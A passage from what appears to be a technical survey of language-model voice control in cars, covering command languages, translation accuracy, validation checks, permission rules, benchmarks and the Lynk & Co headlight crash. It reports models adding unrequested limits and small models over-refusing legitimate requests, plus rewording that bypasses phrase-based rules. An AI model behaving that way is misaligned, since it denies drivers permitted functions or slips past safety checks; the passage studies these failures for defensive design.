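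The hardest part is the command language. Models are trained on huge amounts of code in common languages such as Python but very little in languages like AutoIR. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) cites many studies in which performance fell sharply in languages with little training data. Engineers can compensate by describing the language in the prompt and adding examples. The Munich prototype uses a fixed set of examples. Autoware.Flex instead searches a knowledge base for entries that resemble the request and adds them to the prompt. Each entry pairs a type of instruction with the correct AutoIR program.

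Engineers can also make sure the output is well formed. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) distinguishes checking and repairing a finished program from constraining the model while it writes. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding rules out the tokens that would break the grammar of the command language.

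A grammatically correct program can still name something that does not exist, such as a parameter from an older version of Autoware. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) addresses this by taking the list of permitted names from the running system as the program is being written. The tests covered SQL and two other programming languages, not driving, but the method would suit AutoIR well.

A well-formed program can still fail to solve the problem it was written for, as Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) found in *FixDrive*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write μDrive rules to prevent a repeat of a recorded crash, near miss or traffic offence, rather than to carry out a spoken request. They gave the model a form with fixed fields for the parts of a rule, and explained every event, condition and action in plain words, with units. For each of eight incidents, they generated 20 sets of rules and tested each in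 a simulator. The share that solved the problem ranged from 15% to 100%, and was half or less in six of the eight incidents.

Sun and colleagues could keep only the rules that worked because their system runs offline and can take ten minutes, but a driver who has just asked for more distance needs a good program on the first attempt. Translating a clear request should be easier than diagnosing a crash, and newer models would do better at both. Still, testing in the simulator revealed failures that checking form alone would have missed.

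### How often the translation is right

Both Autoware teams tested their translation on 200 items of their own.

| System | Help given to the model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware.Flex | Knowledge base of worked examples | 87% |
| Autoware.Flex | Autoware manual | 32% |
| Munich | Description of the language, vehicle status, worked examples | 97% |
| Munich | The same without vehicle status | 96% |
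| Munich | The same without worked examples | 73% |
| Munich | Description of the language only | 66% |

The figures for Autoware.Flex include the 30 sentences unrelated to driving, which the system only had to ignore. The filter made at most two errors, so accuracy on the driving instructions alone was about 85%, and about 20% with the manual.

The two systems also made different kinds of errors. In Autoware.Flex, accuracy was 95.5% for the module and the node, 93.5% for the parameter and 87% for the value. If these scores are cumulative, as they appear to be, half of the 26 errors were wrong values for the right parameter. A bounds check would catch only the extreme values. In the Munich test, the model chose the wrong category or action in five of the six errors. The sixth was a parameter error, in which it confused sideways with forward acceleration.

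Seegert and colleagues suspect that the Munich language is easier for a model to write, because its commands leave out the internal structure of Autoware. That seems plausible, but the 97% and 87% figures don't establish it, because the two teams used different test sentences, languages and models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Munich, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max for Autoware.Flex). The Munich set also contained many requests for information and trip control, such as "Start driving autonomously", which leave little to interpret. A fair comparison would have one model translate the same sentences into both languages.

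Comparisons within each system are more reliable, and both favor worked examples. Examples raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in Munich, and in Autoware.Flex they led to accuracy 55 points higher than the manual did. Anyone building such a translator should therefore collect examples before improving the documentation. A stronger model would probably depend less on examples.

Real drivers may get worse results than either test suggests. The developers wrote the test sentences, and the Munich team used a speech synthesiser to read theirs aloud, without the mumbling or mid-sentence changes of real speech. Even if 97% of instructions are translated correctly, a driver who gives ten on a trip has about a one in four chance of at least one mistranslation, if the errors are independent.

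### Hints instead of instructions

Some requests, like the remark about motion sickness in the Talk2Drive trials, only hint at how the car should drive. For such hints, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, restrict the model to choosing an aggressive, normal or conservative driving style, so it never writes numerical values itself. Each style has three intensity levels, and each level has a fixed set of values for Apollo's planner, such as how strongly to avoid sudden changes in acceleration. The team obtained these values beforehand from 425 valid simulated lane changes, which an algorithm sorted into three groups by how the car had moved.

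Bi and colleagues tested seven fairly small models with 80 commands of each type. When the command stated the driving style openly, the models chose the correct style in 94% of cases on average, and in 97% when the prompt included three similar examples from a collection. For implicit commands, which only hint at the style, the average was 72% without examples and 82% with them. Language models wrote and labelled the examples, so the labels reflect the models' interpretations of the hints. Bi and colleagues still plan to test whether drivers agree.

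Fixed values make the result predictable, but somebody has to check that the labels match the behaviour. In simulated motorway drives, lane changes took 2.5 to 3.7 seconds in the aggressive style and 5.2 to 6.2 seconds in the conservative one, as intended. Within the aggressive style, however, the order of the three levels was reversed, and level 3, which was meant to be the most aggressive, produced the slowest and gentlest lane changes. A passenger who asked for a higher level to get a sportier ride would have got a calmer one, even if the model had translated the request correctly.

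Styles can't express the lorry request because none of them includes a 90 km/h limit. A production system would probably need styles for hints and a fuller language for explicit requests.

### The lorry request in μDrive

"Keep further back from that lorry and don't go over 90 until we leave the motorway" fits into one μDrive rule:

```
rule "Longer gap, at most 90"
trigger
  always
condition
  is_motorway
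then
  follow_dist(63)
  max_speed(90)
until
  exiting_motorway
end
```

The program is short and clear, but much of it did not come from the driver:

| The driver's words | In the program | What the translation had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep further back" | `follow_dist(63)` | How far, and whether to set a distance or a time |
| "from that lorry" | No equivalent | Whether it is acceptable to apply the gap to any vehicle ahead |
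| "don't go over 90" | `max_speed(90)` | That 90 means km/h and is a limit; `cruise_speed(90)` would make it the normal speed |
| "until we leave the motorway" | `exiting_motorway` | That both limits end there, and whether joining another motorway counts as leaving |

The figure of 63 metres comes from the 2.5-second gap in the first version of this example. At 90 km/h the car covers 25 metres per second, or 62.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. But μDrive sets a fixed distance, so in a queue moving at 30 km/h the car would still leave 63 metres free, and other drivers would keep moving into the space.

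Planners often calculate the gap from several settings instead. Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise* gives this formula:

safe distance = own speed × idling time + own speed² / (2 × own braking) − speed of vehicle ahead² / (2 × its braking) + margin

The idling time is how long the car takes to detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing down. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and the settings assume equal braking, the two middle terms cancel. With an idling time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres (invented values), the gap at 90 km/h (25 m/s) is 25 × 1.5 + 5 = 42.5 metres.

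To increase this gap to 62.5 metres, the software could add 20 metres to the margin or 0.8 seconds to the idling time. The driver would notice no difference between the two at 90 km/h. At 30 km/h, the larger margin gives a gap of about 38 metres, while the longer idling time gives about 24 metres. The longer idling time is probably closer to what the driver wants, but the word "further" doesn't specify which value to change.

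It seems better for ordinary software to make this choice than the language model, since many of the errors in Autoware.Flex were wrong values. The model could write "increase the gap by one step", and the software could work out the numbers. Engineers can then test each step once, and the same words will have the same effect every time. If the driver names a distance, the model only has to copy it.

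The rule also needs a trigger that starts it immediately, such as `always`. The event `entering_motorway` would not occur until the next motorway, because the car is already on one. With `always`, however, the rule will start again on the next motorway, where the condition `is_motorway` will also be true, perhaps a week later and with no lorry nearby. To prevent this, the software has to delete the rule as soon as it ends, which μDrive allows with an action called `clear_rule`.

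## Checking form and meaning: syntax and semantics

The syntax check starts with a parser, a program that breaks down the model's output according to the command language's grammar and rejects whatever doesn't fit. Wang and colleagues built the μDrive parser with ANTLR, a common tool that generates a parser from a written grammar. The parser takes about 2 milliseconds for a rule with one action and 25 milliseconds for twenty longer rules. Translation takes a second or two, so drivers won't notice the added delay.

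The grammar only specifies how the parts fit together. A schema also specifies which commands exist, which parameters each one takes and which values are valid. If a schema requires `max_speed` to take a single number from 30 to 130, `max_speed("slow")` fails because "slow" is not a number, and `max_speed(900)` fails because 900 is out of range. μDrive's light command accepts only high beam, low beam, fog light and warning flash, so `set_light(blue)` also fails.

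Units need more care, because μDrive programs contain bare numbers and the language takes every speed as km/h. An American driver who says "don't go over 55" means 55 mph, or about 89 km/h. If the model copies the number, `max_speed(55)` has the right type and a reasonable size, but it limits the car to 34 mph on the motorway. A language that required `55 mph` or `55 km/h` would make the model's choice of unit visible to later checks, though the model could still choose the wrong one.

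### The Munich interface node

Seegert and colleagues put these tests into the Munich prototype's interface node, the software that runs only actions on a hand-made list, within set bounds. Each action on the list triggers a specific step in Autoware, such as changing a parameter or calling a service. The node typically carries out a command in less than a millisecond.

This protection doesn't depend on the model. If the model invents a function, or a voice on the radio gives the car an order, the worst result is an action already on the list. But the list can include dangerous actions. The Munich list contains an override for traffic lights, which is how the simulated car drove through a red light.

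### Generating only well-formed output

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents errors of form, but some developers avoid it and check the output afterwards. In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) describes an in-car assistant whose model writes without this constraint. Software then parses the output and gives the model up to three attempts to repair it. Matveev cites evidence that constraining the output slightly but measurably reduces accuracy.

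Some requests also have no translation. If a passenger says "follow the blue car" and the language has no term for a particular car, a model writing freely might produce a malformed command, which the parser would reject. Under a grammar constraint, the model has to produce a valid command, perhaps one that shortens the following distance. The language therefore needs a command for "this request cannot be expressed", and the model needs examples of when to use it.

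Describing the grammar in the prompt is a much weaker measure than constrained generation. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) gave eight model variants a grammar and a list of permitted symbols, and asked each to correct a rule about safe driving conditions. One variant of DeepSeek wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets and web-page formatting marks. Gaaloul and colleagues consider such output unsafe to apply, and plan to add a parser that rejects it. A parser is worth keeping even with constrained generation, in case the generator and parser use different versions of the grammar.

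### Valid commands with the wrong meaning

The software can carry out a command that passes the syntax check, but the check cannot establish that the speaker wanted it. This limitation matters more as models improve. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested models as in-car assistants with 58 tools, which are functions such as opening a window or setting a destination. On ordinary tasks, GPT-4.1 made an invalid call in 12% of cases and took a wrong action in 21%. For GPT-5, invalid calls fell to 3%, but wrong actions fell only to 18%.

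In one example on the CAR-bench website, a user asks the assistant to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. The car has a stored preference of 50%. The assistant checks the weather, warns about rain, waits for the user to confirm, and then opens the sunroof to 100%. Its calls are valid and it breaks none of the car's rules, but it never looks up the preference.

The five Munich translation errors in which the model chose the wrong category or action were probably of this kind. Seegert and colleagues describe them as differences of interpretation, which suggests that the commands were well formed. If so, the interface node would have let them through. A bounds check is unlikely to catch the error when a passenger wants a lower speed and the model writes a valid command to end the drive.

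Gaaloul and colleagues' original rule disagreed with the simulator in 27 of 198 test drives, while all eight corrected versions matched the simulator in every drive. However, some models did so by introducing a less obvious kind of error, adding limits that the stated operating conditions did not support. For instance, a requirement that a value be above 0 became a requirement that it be between 0 and 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the grammar and got the top rating for the clarity of its explanation, but only 0.2 out of 1 for whether the rule's conditions were justified.

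Extra limits are easy to accept because they look cautious. In the lorry request, a model could turn "don't go over 90" into `speed_range(80, 90)`. This is valid μDrive and keeps the driver's maximum, but it adds a minimum of 80 that nobody asked for and that would be dangerous when approaching a traffic queue.

### Running the lorry rule on paper

A parser will not find the fault in either trigger for the lorry rule, `entering_motorway` or `always`. μDrive's published semantics, which define exactly what its programs do, are simple enough for a reader to show both faults by hand. At each time step, the software compares every rule with the current scene and a set of current events, which always includes the special event `always`.

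The table shows how two versions of the rule behave during a trip. They differ only in the trigger; both have the condition `is_motorway` and the exit event `exiting_motorway`.

| Moment in the trip | Trigger `entering_motorway` | Trigger `always` | What the driver asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, already on the motorway | Off | On | On |
| On the road after the exit | Off | Off | Off |
| On the next motorway | On | On | Off |

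The `always` version can also fail at the exit. μDrive tests conditions only when a rule starts. Suppose the exit event lasts for one time step, but the map still classes the slip road as motorway for another second. The software ends the rule at the exit event, then starts it again at the next step because the trigger and the condition both hold. No second exit event occurs to end the rule, so it still sets a following distance of 63 metres when the car drives through town.

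Instead of a rule, the driver could use μDrive actions that take effect immediately. These would set the gap and speed correctly, but they have no exit event, so they would not end at the exit. A command language for spoken requests should probably have a "once" option that deletes a rule the first time it ends.

Software can also run this test. Before accepting a rule, it could simulate the rule on a few short standard trips and compare when the rule is active with when it should be. Someone still has to specify when it should be active, but most spoken requests probably fit a few patterns, such as "from now until an event, once".

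### Tracing every name and number to a source

"That lorry" has to refer to an object the perception system is tracking. The translation should therefore carry an identifier, such as vehicle 17, and the semantic check should confirm that vehicle 17 exists, is a lorry and is ahead of the car. If two lorries fit, the car should ask which one. μDrive has no place for such an identifier, so the software would have to store it alongside the rule and separately check whether that lorry is still the vehicle in front.

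*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) applies this test to an in-car assistant. Its software, AgentGuardUtil, checks whether every identifier in the model's proposed calls appears in the data that earlier calls returned. If the model proposes navigating to a place whose identifier does not appear there, the software blocks the call, so the model cannot use an identifier it made up.

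The same idea works for numbers. In the lorry rule, 90 comes from the driver's words, and 63 comes from a 2.5-second gap at that speed. That gap should be in a table of defaults. The 80 in `speed_range(80, 90)` has no source, so a check that required one for every number would flag it. Missing data needs similar treatment. In Matveev's assistant, the program stops as soon as it tries to use a value that the car reports as "unknown", so the model cannot silently replace it with a guess.

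Tracing shows only that a name or number has a source. Vehicle 17 may be a real lorry but not the one the driver meant.

### Simulating the state after the change

A check can also calculate what the car's settings would be after a command and compare them with the current ones. AgentGuardUtil does this for cabin functions. For example, one rule in CAR-bench requires the car to close every window that is open more than 20% when the air conditioning goes on. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is 100% open, and the two rear windows are at 0% and 10%, and the model proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The software calculates the resulting state, finds two windows that break the rule, and returns the two exact calls that would close them. If the model proposed opening all the windows to 50% with the air conditioning on, the software would detect the violation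 before any window moved.

For "keep further back", the obvious test is whether the gap gets longer. If the car is 70 metres behind the lorry at 110 km/h, the command `follow_dist(63)` would bring it 7 metres closer. The translation is defensible because the gap in seconds would grow, from 2.3 at the present speed to 2.5 at 90 km/h, but the driver asked to be further back and would see the lorry get nearer. Comparing the distances before and after would catch this, and the software could then raise the distance or ask the driver.

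Simulation is good at finding results that contradict a clear direction such as "further", "slower" or "warmer". It helps much less when the model has chosen the wrong action, because even a mistaken command to end the drive leads to a consistent state.

### Reading the command back

Checking whether the model has chosen the wrong action means comparing its command with what the speaker wanted, and the speaker is the best judge of that. In Braoui and colleagues' simulated taxi, the model restates each request as a question, "You want me to [action], is this correct?", and the taxi does nothing until the passenger agrees.

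In a test on 33 requests, all the restatements had the correct form and 32 had the correct meaning. The other restated a request to stop as a request to drive more carefully. The passenger could have corrected it by saying no, but someone who needs the taxi to stop doesn't have time for a discussion. Exempting stop requests from confirmation would be safer, because an unnecessary stop request is usually easier to correct than a missed one. The planner would still have to choose a safe place to stop.

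In the taxi, the confirmation question comes from the passenger's words, and the software then turns the confirmed answer into one of three numbers, which is hard to get wrong. With a language like μDrive, the model could restate the request perfectly and then write a faulty rule. The car should therefore read back a sentence generated from the finished command. Fixed templates are better for this than a language model, which might hide the fault. For the `always` version of the lorry rule, a template would produce something like "Whenever you are on a motorway, I will drive at most 90 km/h and stay 63 metres behind any vehicle." A driver who was listening would object to "whenever" and perhaps to "any vehicle".

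After the driver says yes, the software should carry out exactly the command it read aloud. Matveev's assistant stores the complete command while it waits for the answer. If the model translated the request again after the driver's approval, it could produce a different command.

The Munich prototype also gives spoken feedback, but only after execution. A second call to the language model turns the result into a sentence, which takes another 1.8 seconds on average. The feedback accurately reports whether the command went through. This lets the passenger correct a wrong speed limit, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong turn.

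Confirmation also takes attention, and a driver who has to approve every small change will probably start saying yes without listening. It makes sense to ask only when an earlier test has found a problem (two possible lorries, a number without a source, a gap that would shrink) or when a mistake would be hard to undo. A car's permission rules may separately require confirmation before certain actions, however clear the request was.

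### A second model as judge

Developers can avoid bothering the driver by having another language model compare the command with the request. This flexible check can catch wrong actions that tracing and simulation miss, but the two models may make the same mistake. If "further back" is ambiguous to one model, it is likely to be ambiguous to another trained on much the same text.

The simulated taxi has an extreme form of this weakness, although its second step does a different job: it decides whether the passenger needs an explanation. Braoui and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini both to interpret requests and to detect conflicts between the request and the car's behaviour. The second step uses the confirmed interpretation without the passenger's original words. If the first step misinterpreted "stop" as "drive more carefully", the passenger confirmed this by mistake and the car drove carefully,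 the second step would report no conflict.

A judge is more useful if it comes from a different developer and receives the driver's actual words and the scene, but not the first model's explanation. The ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a clear explanation can accompany a badly grounded rule. Even with these precautions, a judge's approval is weaker evidence than a passed test in ordinary code. AgentGuardUtil limits its judge accordingly. Ordinary code raises all objections and marks some as uncertain, and the judge can only confirm or dismiss the uncertain ones.

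### AgentGuardUtil as a whole

AgentGuardUtil combines most of these methods. When a conversation starts, a language model translates the car's written policy into typed rules, such as prohibitions, confirmations and automatic actions. It also writes the rules in a form that software can run, where it can. The air-conditioning rule becomes an instruction to read the window positions, compare each with 20, and close those above it. Software checks the functions and arguments against the car's real tools. If it cannot validate the closing action, the rule remains only as advice. The system stores the result, so it does this only once per policy.

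The assistant's model (Claude Opus 4.8 in the tests) then drafts a reply, a set of calls or both. The draft goes through a simulation like the air-conditioning one and 25 gates, each a piece of ordinary code that tests one thing. One gate compares arguments with the schema and would reject a window called FRONT if the car has no such value. Another checks that the driver has said yes where the policy requires it. A third rejects the sentence "I have closed all windows" if no call closed them. Any failed checks go back to the model, which revises the draft, and the gates test it again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

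Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition based on CAR-bench. The benchmark has about 250 public tasks and 19 policy rules, and a language model plays the user. There are three types of task. Base tasks are ordinary requests. In hallucination tasks, the organisers have removed something the assistant needs, such as the function that moves the sunshade, and the assistant must admit that it can't help. In disambiguation tasks, the request is unclear, and the assistant must look for the answer in the car's data and ask the user only if it isn't there, because an unnecessary question counts as a failure.

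The assistant attempts each task three times. The main score, Pass^3, counts only tasks that it solves every time, while Pass@3 counts those it solves at least once. In the original tests, GPT-5 solved 68% of the disambiguation tasks at least once but only 36% every time. Kirmayr and colleagues examined its inconsistent results and found that about 90% of the disambiguation failures occurred because it acted before it had the necessary information.

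The competition used 30 hidden tasks, ten of each type:

| | Solved all three times | Solved at least once | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 50.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentGuardUtil | 53.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Its hallucination tasks | 70.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Its base tasks | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Its disambiguation tasks | 40.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

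On the main score, AgentGuardUtil beat the baseline by one task out of 30, which could easily be luck. The results by task type are more informative, even with only ten tasks of each type. The system did best where code can look up the answer, such as whether a function exists, and worst on unclear requests. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code can verify that the assistant asked a question and got a yes, but not whether it should have asked.

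Other entries did better. Matveev's assistant solved 60% of the hidden tasks every time. Engineers had written its policy rules by hand as code inside the tools, so a call to open a window ran the relevant checks automatically. It achieved this score with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model with which the organisers' baseline scored 13.3%. The unchanged system also scored 60% with GPT-5.5. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 70%. That system gives the model written advice instead of coding policy rules into the tools. Another model distilled the advice by comparing successful and failed attempts.

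These entries used different models, so their scores don't show which method is best. Advice can raise the average score, as TRACE demonstrates, but the model may not follow it, whereas a coded rule runs every time. A carmaker knows its own policy in advance, so it doesn't need a language model to translate it into rules at the start of a conversation. Engineers could write the rules by hand, as in Matveev's assistant, or at least review the translated ones before the car leaves the factory.

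CAR-bench covers cabin functions, navigation, charging and messages, but not driving. AgentGuardUtil would need changes before it could check driving requests. It took 19.2 seconds per turn, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 480 metres, compared with 3.2 seconds for the baseline. It also tends to let drafts through when something goes wrong. If a gate crashes, the system ignores it. If certain objections remain after the last round, the model revises the draft once more, and the published procedure releases it without another check. This keeps a faulty gate from blocking good requests, which is reasonable when the request is to turn on a reading light. For a constraint on driving, if a gate crashes or an objection remains unresolved, the system should send nothing to the planner and tell the driver why.

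## Deciding whether this speaker may have this done now

"Unlock the doors" is a reasonable request in a parked car and a dangerous one at 110 km/h. The translated command is the same in both cases, and it passes the syntax and semantic checks because it is well formed and matches what the speaker meant. The permission check has to distinguish the two cases.

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, treat this decision as a function with four inputs:

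- the command
- the speaker, who may be the driver, a passenger, a child or unknown, along with whether the car has authenticated this person and whether the voice might be a recording
- the state of the vehicle, such as parked, reversing, waiting at a junction or moving at motorway speed
- the functions available to the assistant

Whether the car should carry out a request can depend on who is speaking, what the car is doing, and which functions the carmaker connected to the assistant. In a parked car, the driver can have the doors unlocked without confirming, but a speaker the car has not authenticated may have to confirm first. At motorway speed, the car should refuse to unlock them for anyone. If the carmaker never connected the assistant to the locks, the assistant cannot unlock the doors at all.

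### Seven outcomes

Afroze and colleagues use seven outcomes. Having only two, execute and refuse, would group together requests that need quite different replies. In the table, the examples for clarification, emergencies and missing functions are invented, and the others follow those of Afroze and colleagues.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The request is clear, safe, permitted and possible | The driver of a parked car asks for a temperature of 72 degrees |
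| Refuse | The function exists, but the request is unsafe or the speaker lacks permission | Someone asks to unlock the doors at motorway speed |
| Clarify | The request is ambiguous or incomplete | A passenger says "open it" when a window and the sunroof are both closed |
| Require confirmation | The request may be fine, but it affects safety, access or privacy | A passenger in a parked car asks to unlock all the doors |
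| Require manual control | The driver should do this with the car's own controls | The driver asks to turn off lane assist at motorway speed |
| Emergency response | The words or the situation point to an emergency | The driver says "my chest hurts and I can't breathe" |
| No tool call | The assistant has no such function | A passenger asks for a seat massage in a car without one |

The person asking needs to know whether the car is refusing the request or lacks the function. A driver who hears "not while we're moving" can pull over and ask again, which would be pointless if the car couldn't do it at all.

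In the semantic check, the speaker is the right person to confirm what they meant. Permission, however, has to come from someone entitled to give it, usually the driver. If a passenger asks to unlock the doors and then says yes to a confirmation prompt, that answer shows only that the passenger meant the request.

Manual control requires a driver and something to operate. A robotaxi like Tesla's Cybercab has neither, so it would have to refuse such requests or pass them to remote staff.

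### How well language models make the decision

Afroze and colleagues wrote 202 scenarios and assigned each a correct outcome. Refusal is correct in 57 of them, execution in 41, no tool call in 28, an emergency response in 16, and each of the other three outcomes in 20. Five models received each scenario with a written policy containing rules for choosing between the outcomes.

| Model | Agreement with the correct outcome | False executes (of 161) | Legitimate requests refused (of 41) | Unclear requests not questioned (of 20) | Emergencies missed (of 16) |
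|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two Llama models are small enough to run inside a car, and they fail in opposite ways. The larger one agrees with the correct outcome more often but makes almost four times as many false executes. The smaller one makes few false executes, partly because it refuses so many requests. Of the 41 legitimate requests, it carried out only 12, refused 17, and responded to the remaining 12 in some other way, such as by asking a needless question.

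The three stronger models made two or three false executes each, which is too small a difference to rank them. But this count leaves out other mistakes that could still lead to a wrong action. Each Gemini model refused only 44 of the 57 requests it should have refused. Most of the other 13 did not execute anything either. That is harmless if the model answers that the function is missing, but if it asks for confirmation, the speaker can have the request carried out by saying yes. The three models also had trouble deciding when to hand over to the driver, and got 13, 16 and 17 of the 20 scenarios that called for it right.

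Afroze and colleagues derived the correct outcomes from the same policy that they put in the prompt. The models' errors were therefore mostly failures to apply rules in the prompt. Ordinary code avoids such failures when a rule is precise, such as "no unlocking above 0 km/h".

A second experiment shows how much the wording of the policy matters, at least for a small model. Afroze and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B three versions of the prompt. With only the list of outcomes and the required format, it refused 37 of the 41 legitimate requests. With general advice about vehicle safety, it refused all 41. This version produced no false executes, but its overall agreement was 28.2%, the same as a program that refuses everything would score. With the detailed policy, the model refused only 17 legitimate requests and agreement rose to 40.1%, but false executes rose from none to six.

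The benchmark is limited as evidence about real cars. The team wrote both the scenarios and the answers, and chose cases near the boundaries between outcomes, so the error rates don't show how often a car would go wrong in daily use. The three stronger models' false-execute rates are uncertain because each is based on only two or three cases. The benchmark also counts every false execute the same, whether it affects the radio or the doors.

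Afroze and colleagues conclude that a language model should not make the final decision on safety. They want an independent layer to check the function's permissions and the vehicle's state before anything happens. This layer only needs to be able to block actions. It would keep the doors locked at speed even if the model had approved unlocking them, but it couldn't help if the model opened the wrong window when the system should have asked the speaker which one.

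### When the car is unsure who is speaking

The benchmark also takes the speaker's identity as given. Real cars have to infer it from cues such as the sound of the voice and which microphone picked it up, and they will sometimes be wrong. Afroze and colleagues leave this problem, along with faulty transcripts, for later work.

The car can rely less on identifying the speaker if it checks the vehicle's state first. Speed is easy to measure, and no speaker should be able to open a door at 110 km/h, so the car can refuse that request without identifying who made it. Identity matters for requests that the vehicle's state doesn't rule out, such as unlocking a parked car. A speaker the car can't identify should get no more permissions than a stranger would, even if an owner whose voice is changed by a cold then has to use the door handle.

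### The Lynk & Co crash

On 25 February 2026, a driver from Guangxi in southern China was on an unlit motorway at night in a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV from a Geely brand. The cabin was too bright, so the driver told the car to turn off all the reading lights, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Бъг в гласова команда изключва светлините по време на движение*. The car's software took this as an order to turn off all the vehicle's lights (Internet Info Agency, 2026), and the headlights went out.

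The driver used voice again to ask for the lights back on, but the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. The car hit a guardrail seconds after the lights went out. The driver was unhurt and no other vehicle was involved.

Few voice-control failures are as well documented as this crash. There is both a dashcam video and a confirmation from the company, as Ismail (2026) notes in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) reports that a passenger gave the command, while most other reports say the driver did. It is also unclear whether a language model or older voice software misread the request.

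The next day Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, apologised on the social network Weibo and announced a software update, which the company sent to the cars over the air. Mu wrote that drivers could from then on turn off a moving car's headlights only by hand, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). According to the AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), the company did not formally recall the cars, although some experts argued that it should have.

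### Three separate failures

The software turned "all reading lights" into "all lights". A semantic check that traced the command back to the driver's words could have detected that "reading" was missing. But no such check will catch every misreading, so a car shouldn't depend on one to stop a misread request from affecting its headlights.

The car also had no effective interlock between the voice system and the headlights. An interlock is a rule that blocks an action while some condition holds, such as the one that keeps a washing machine's door locked during the spin. The lack of an effective interlock was the most serious failure, because one would have prevented the crash however badly the software misread the request.

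Finally, the driver had no quick way to undo the mistake. The spoken request failed. Owners told Gasgoo that holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on until the driver can restart the system, but a driver who doesn't know this is unlikely to discover it in a few seconds on a dark motorway.

The update, as Mu described it, adds the missing interlock. In Afroze and colleagues' terms, it moves "headlights off while driving" from execute to manual control. The system may still misread a request about the reading lights and turn off every light in the cabin, but that would be a nuisance rather than a danger. In the statement, Mu did not mention switching the lights back on.

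Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the incident was better seen as a stage in the development of smart cars than as a product-quality failure. Zhang expects voice recognition to need another five to ten years, or longer, to mature. That is a fair account of the misreading but a poor excuse for the missing interlock, which doesn't depend on better speech recognition. Owners of other models from the same brand told Gasgoo that their cars would not turn off the lights in Drive, so the brand's engineers evidently knew how to build one.

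### "Headlights" and "all lights"

After the crash, owners of other cars began testing their own. They found that most cars blocked requests that named the headlights, according to Ismail, but that some accepted vaguer requests about all the lights. Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026) gives details by brand:

| Brand | Turning off the headlights by voice |
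|---|---|
| Zeekr | "Turn off all lights" worked while driving |
| Deepal (S05) | "Turn off all lights" worked while driving |
| Tesla | The car told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Possible only in Park |
| XPeng | Possible only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |

These are informal tests by owners, and results may vary with the model and software version. Zeekr's customer service said that drivers could normally turn off the headlights by voice only in Park. The company therefore had the right rule, but the command "turn off all lights" bypassed it.

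The most likely explanation is that the rule applied only to requests the software had classified as being about headlights, and that a request about "all lights" fell into another class but still switched off the headlights. If so, adding "all lights" to a list of forbidden phrases would not block other wordings, such as "make it completely dark". The wording can also be far from the effect. For example, an XPeng owner could name a shortcut "good night".

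The check should therefore apply to the functions that a command would change. For "turn off all lights", the software first writes out what that means in this car: reading lights, ambient lighting, low beams, high beams, tail lights and so on. It then looks up each function separately. An entry for the low beams, invented for illustration, might look like this:

```
low_beam
  on:   any speaker, any vehicle state  -> execute
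  off:  driver, parked                  -> execute
        anyone else, parked             -> confirm with driver
        any speaker, moving             -> manual control
```

The entry contains no phrases, so rewording a request can't get around it. Misread requests, shortcuts and commands made up by a language model are all checked against the same entry.

The software then has to decide what to do when only some of the functions are allowed. For lights, it can turn off those in the cabin and tell the driver that the headlights are staying on. But if a driver says "swap to the left lane and speed up" and the car may only speed up, speeding up without changing lanes could be worse than doing nothing. By default, the software should therefore carry out part of a request only when the parts are independent.

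Gasgoo describes a somewhat different safeguard that checks speed and darkness, then either rejects a dangerous command or asks for a second confirmation. Confirmation seems too weak for headlights, because a driver who has just asked for the reading lights to go off will say yes to "Turn off the lights?" even if the system is about to turn off the headlights.

### Rules in a prompt and limits in code

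Carmakers can tell a language model what to refuse, or block the action in software that the model cannot change. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in a simulated city where language models drive cars and respond to simulated passengers' requests.

The written rules are in a short guide that a model can load when needed. Under these rules, the model should refuse to open the doors or boot or play video while driving, and should also refuse "any action that compromises vehicle safety". When it refuses, it should explain why to the passenger and suggest an alternative, such as music instead of a film. Separately, software called ConstraintEngine blocks opening a door or the boot when the speed is above zero, and playing video while driving, regardless of the model's output.

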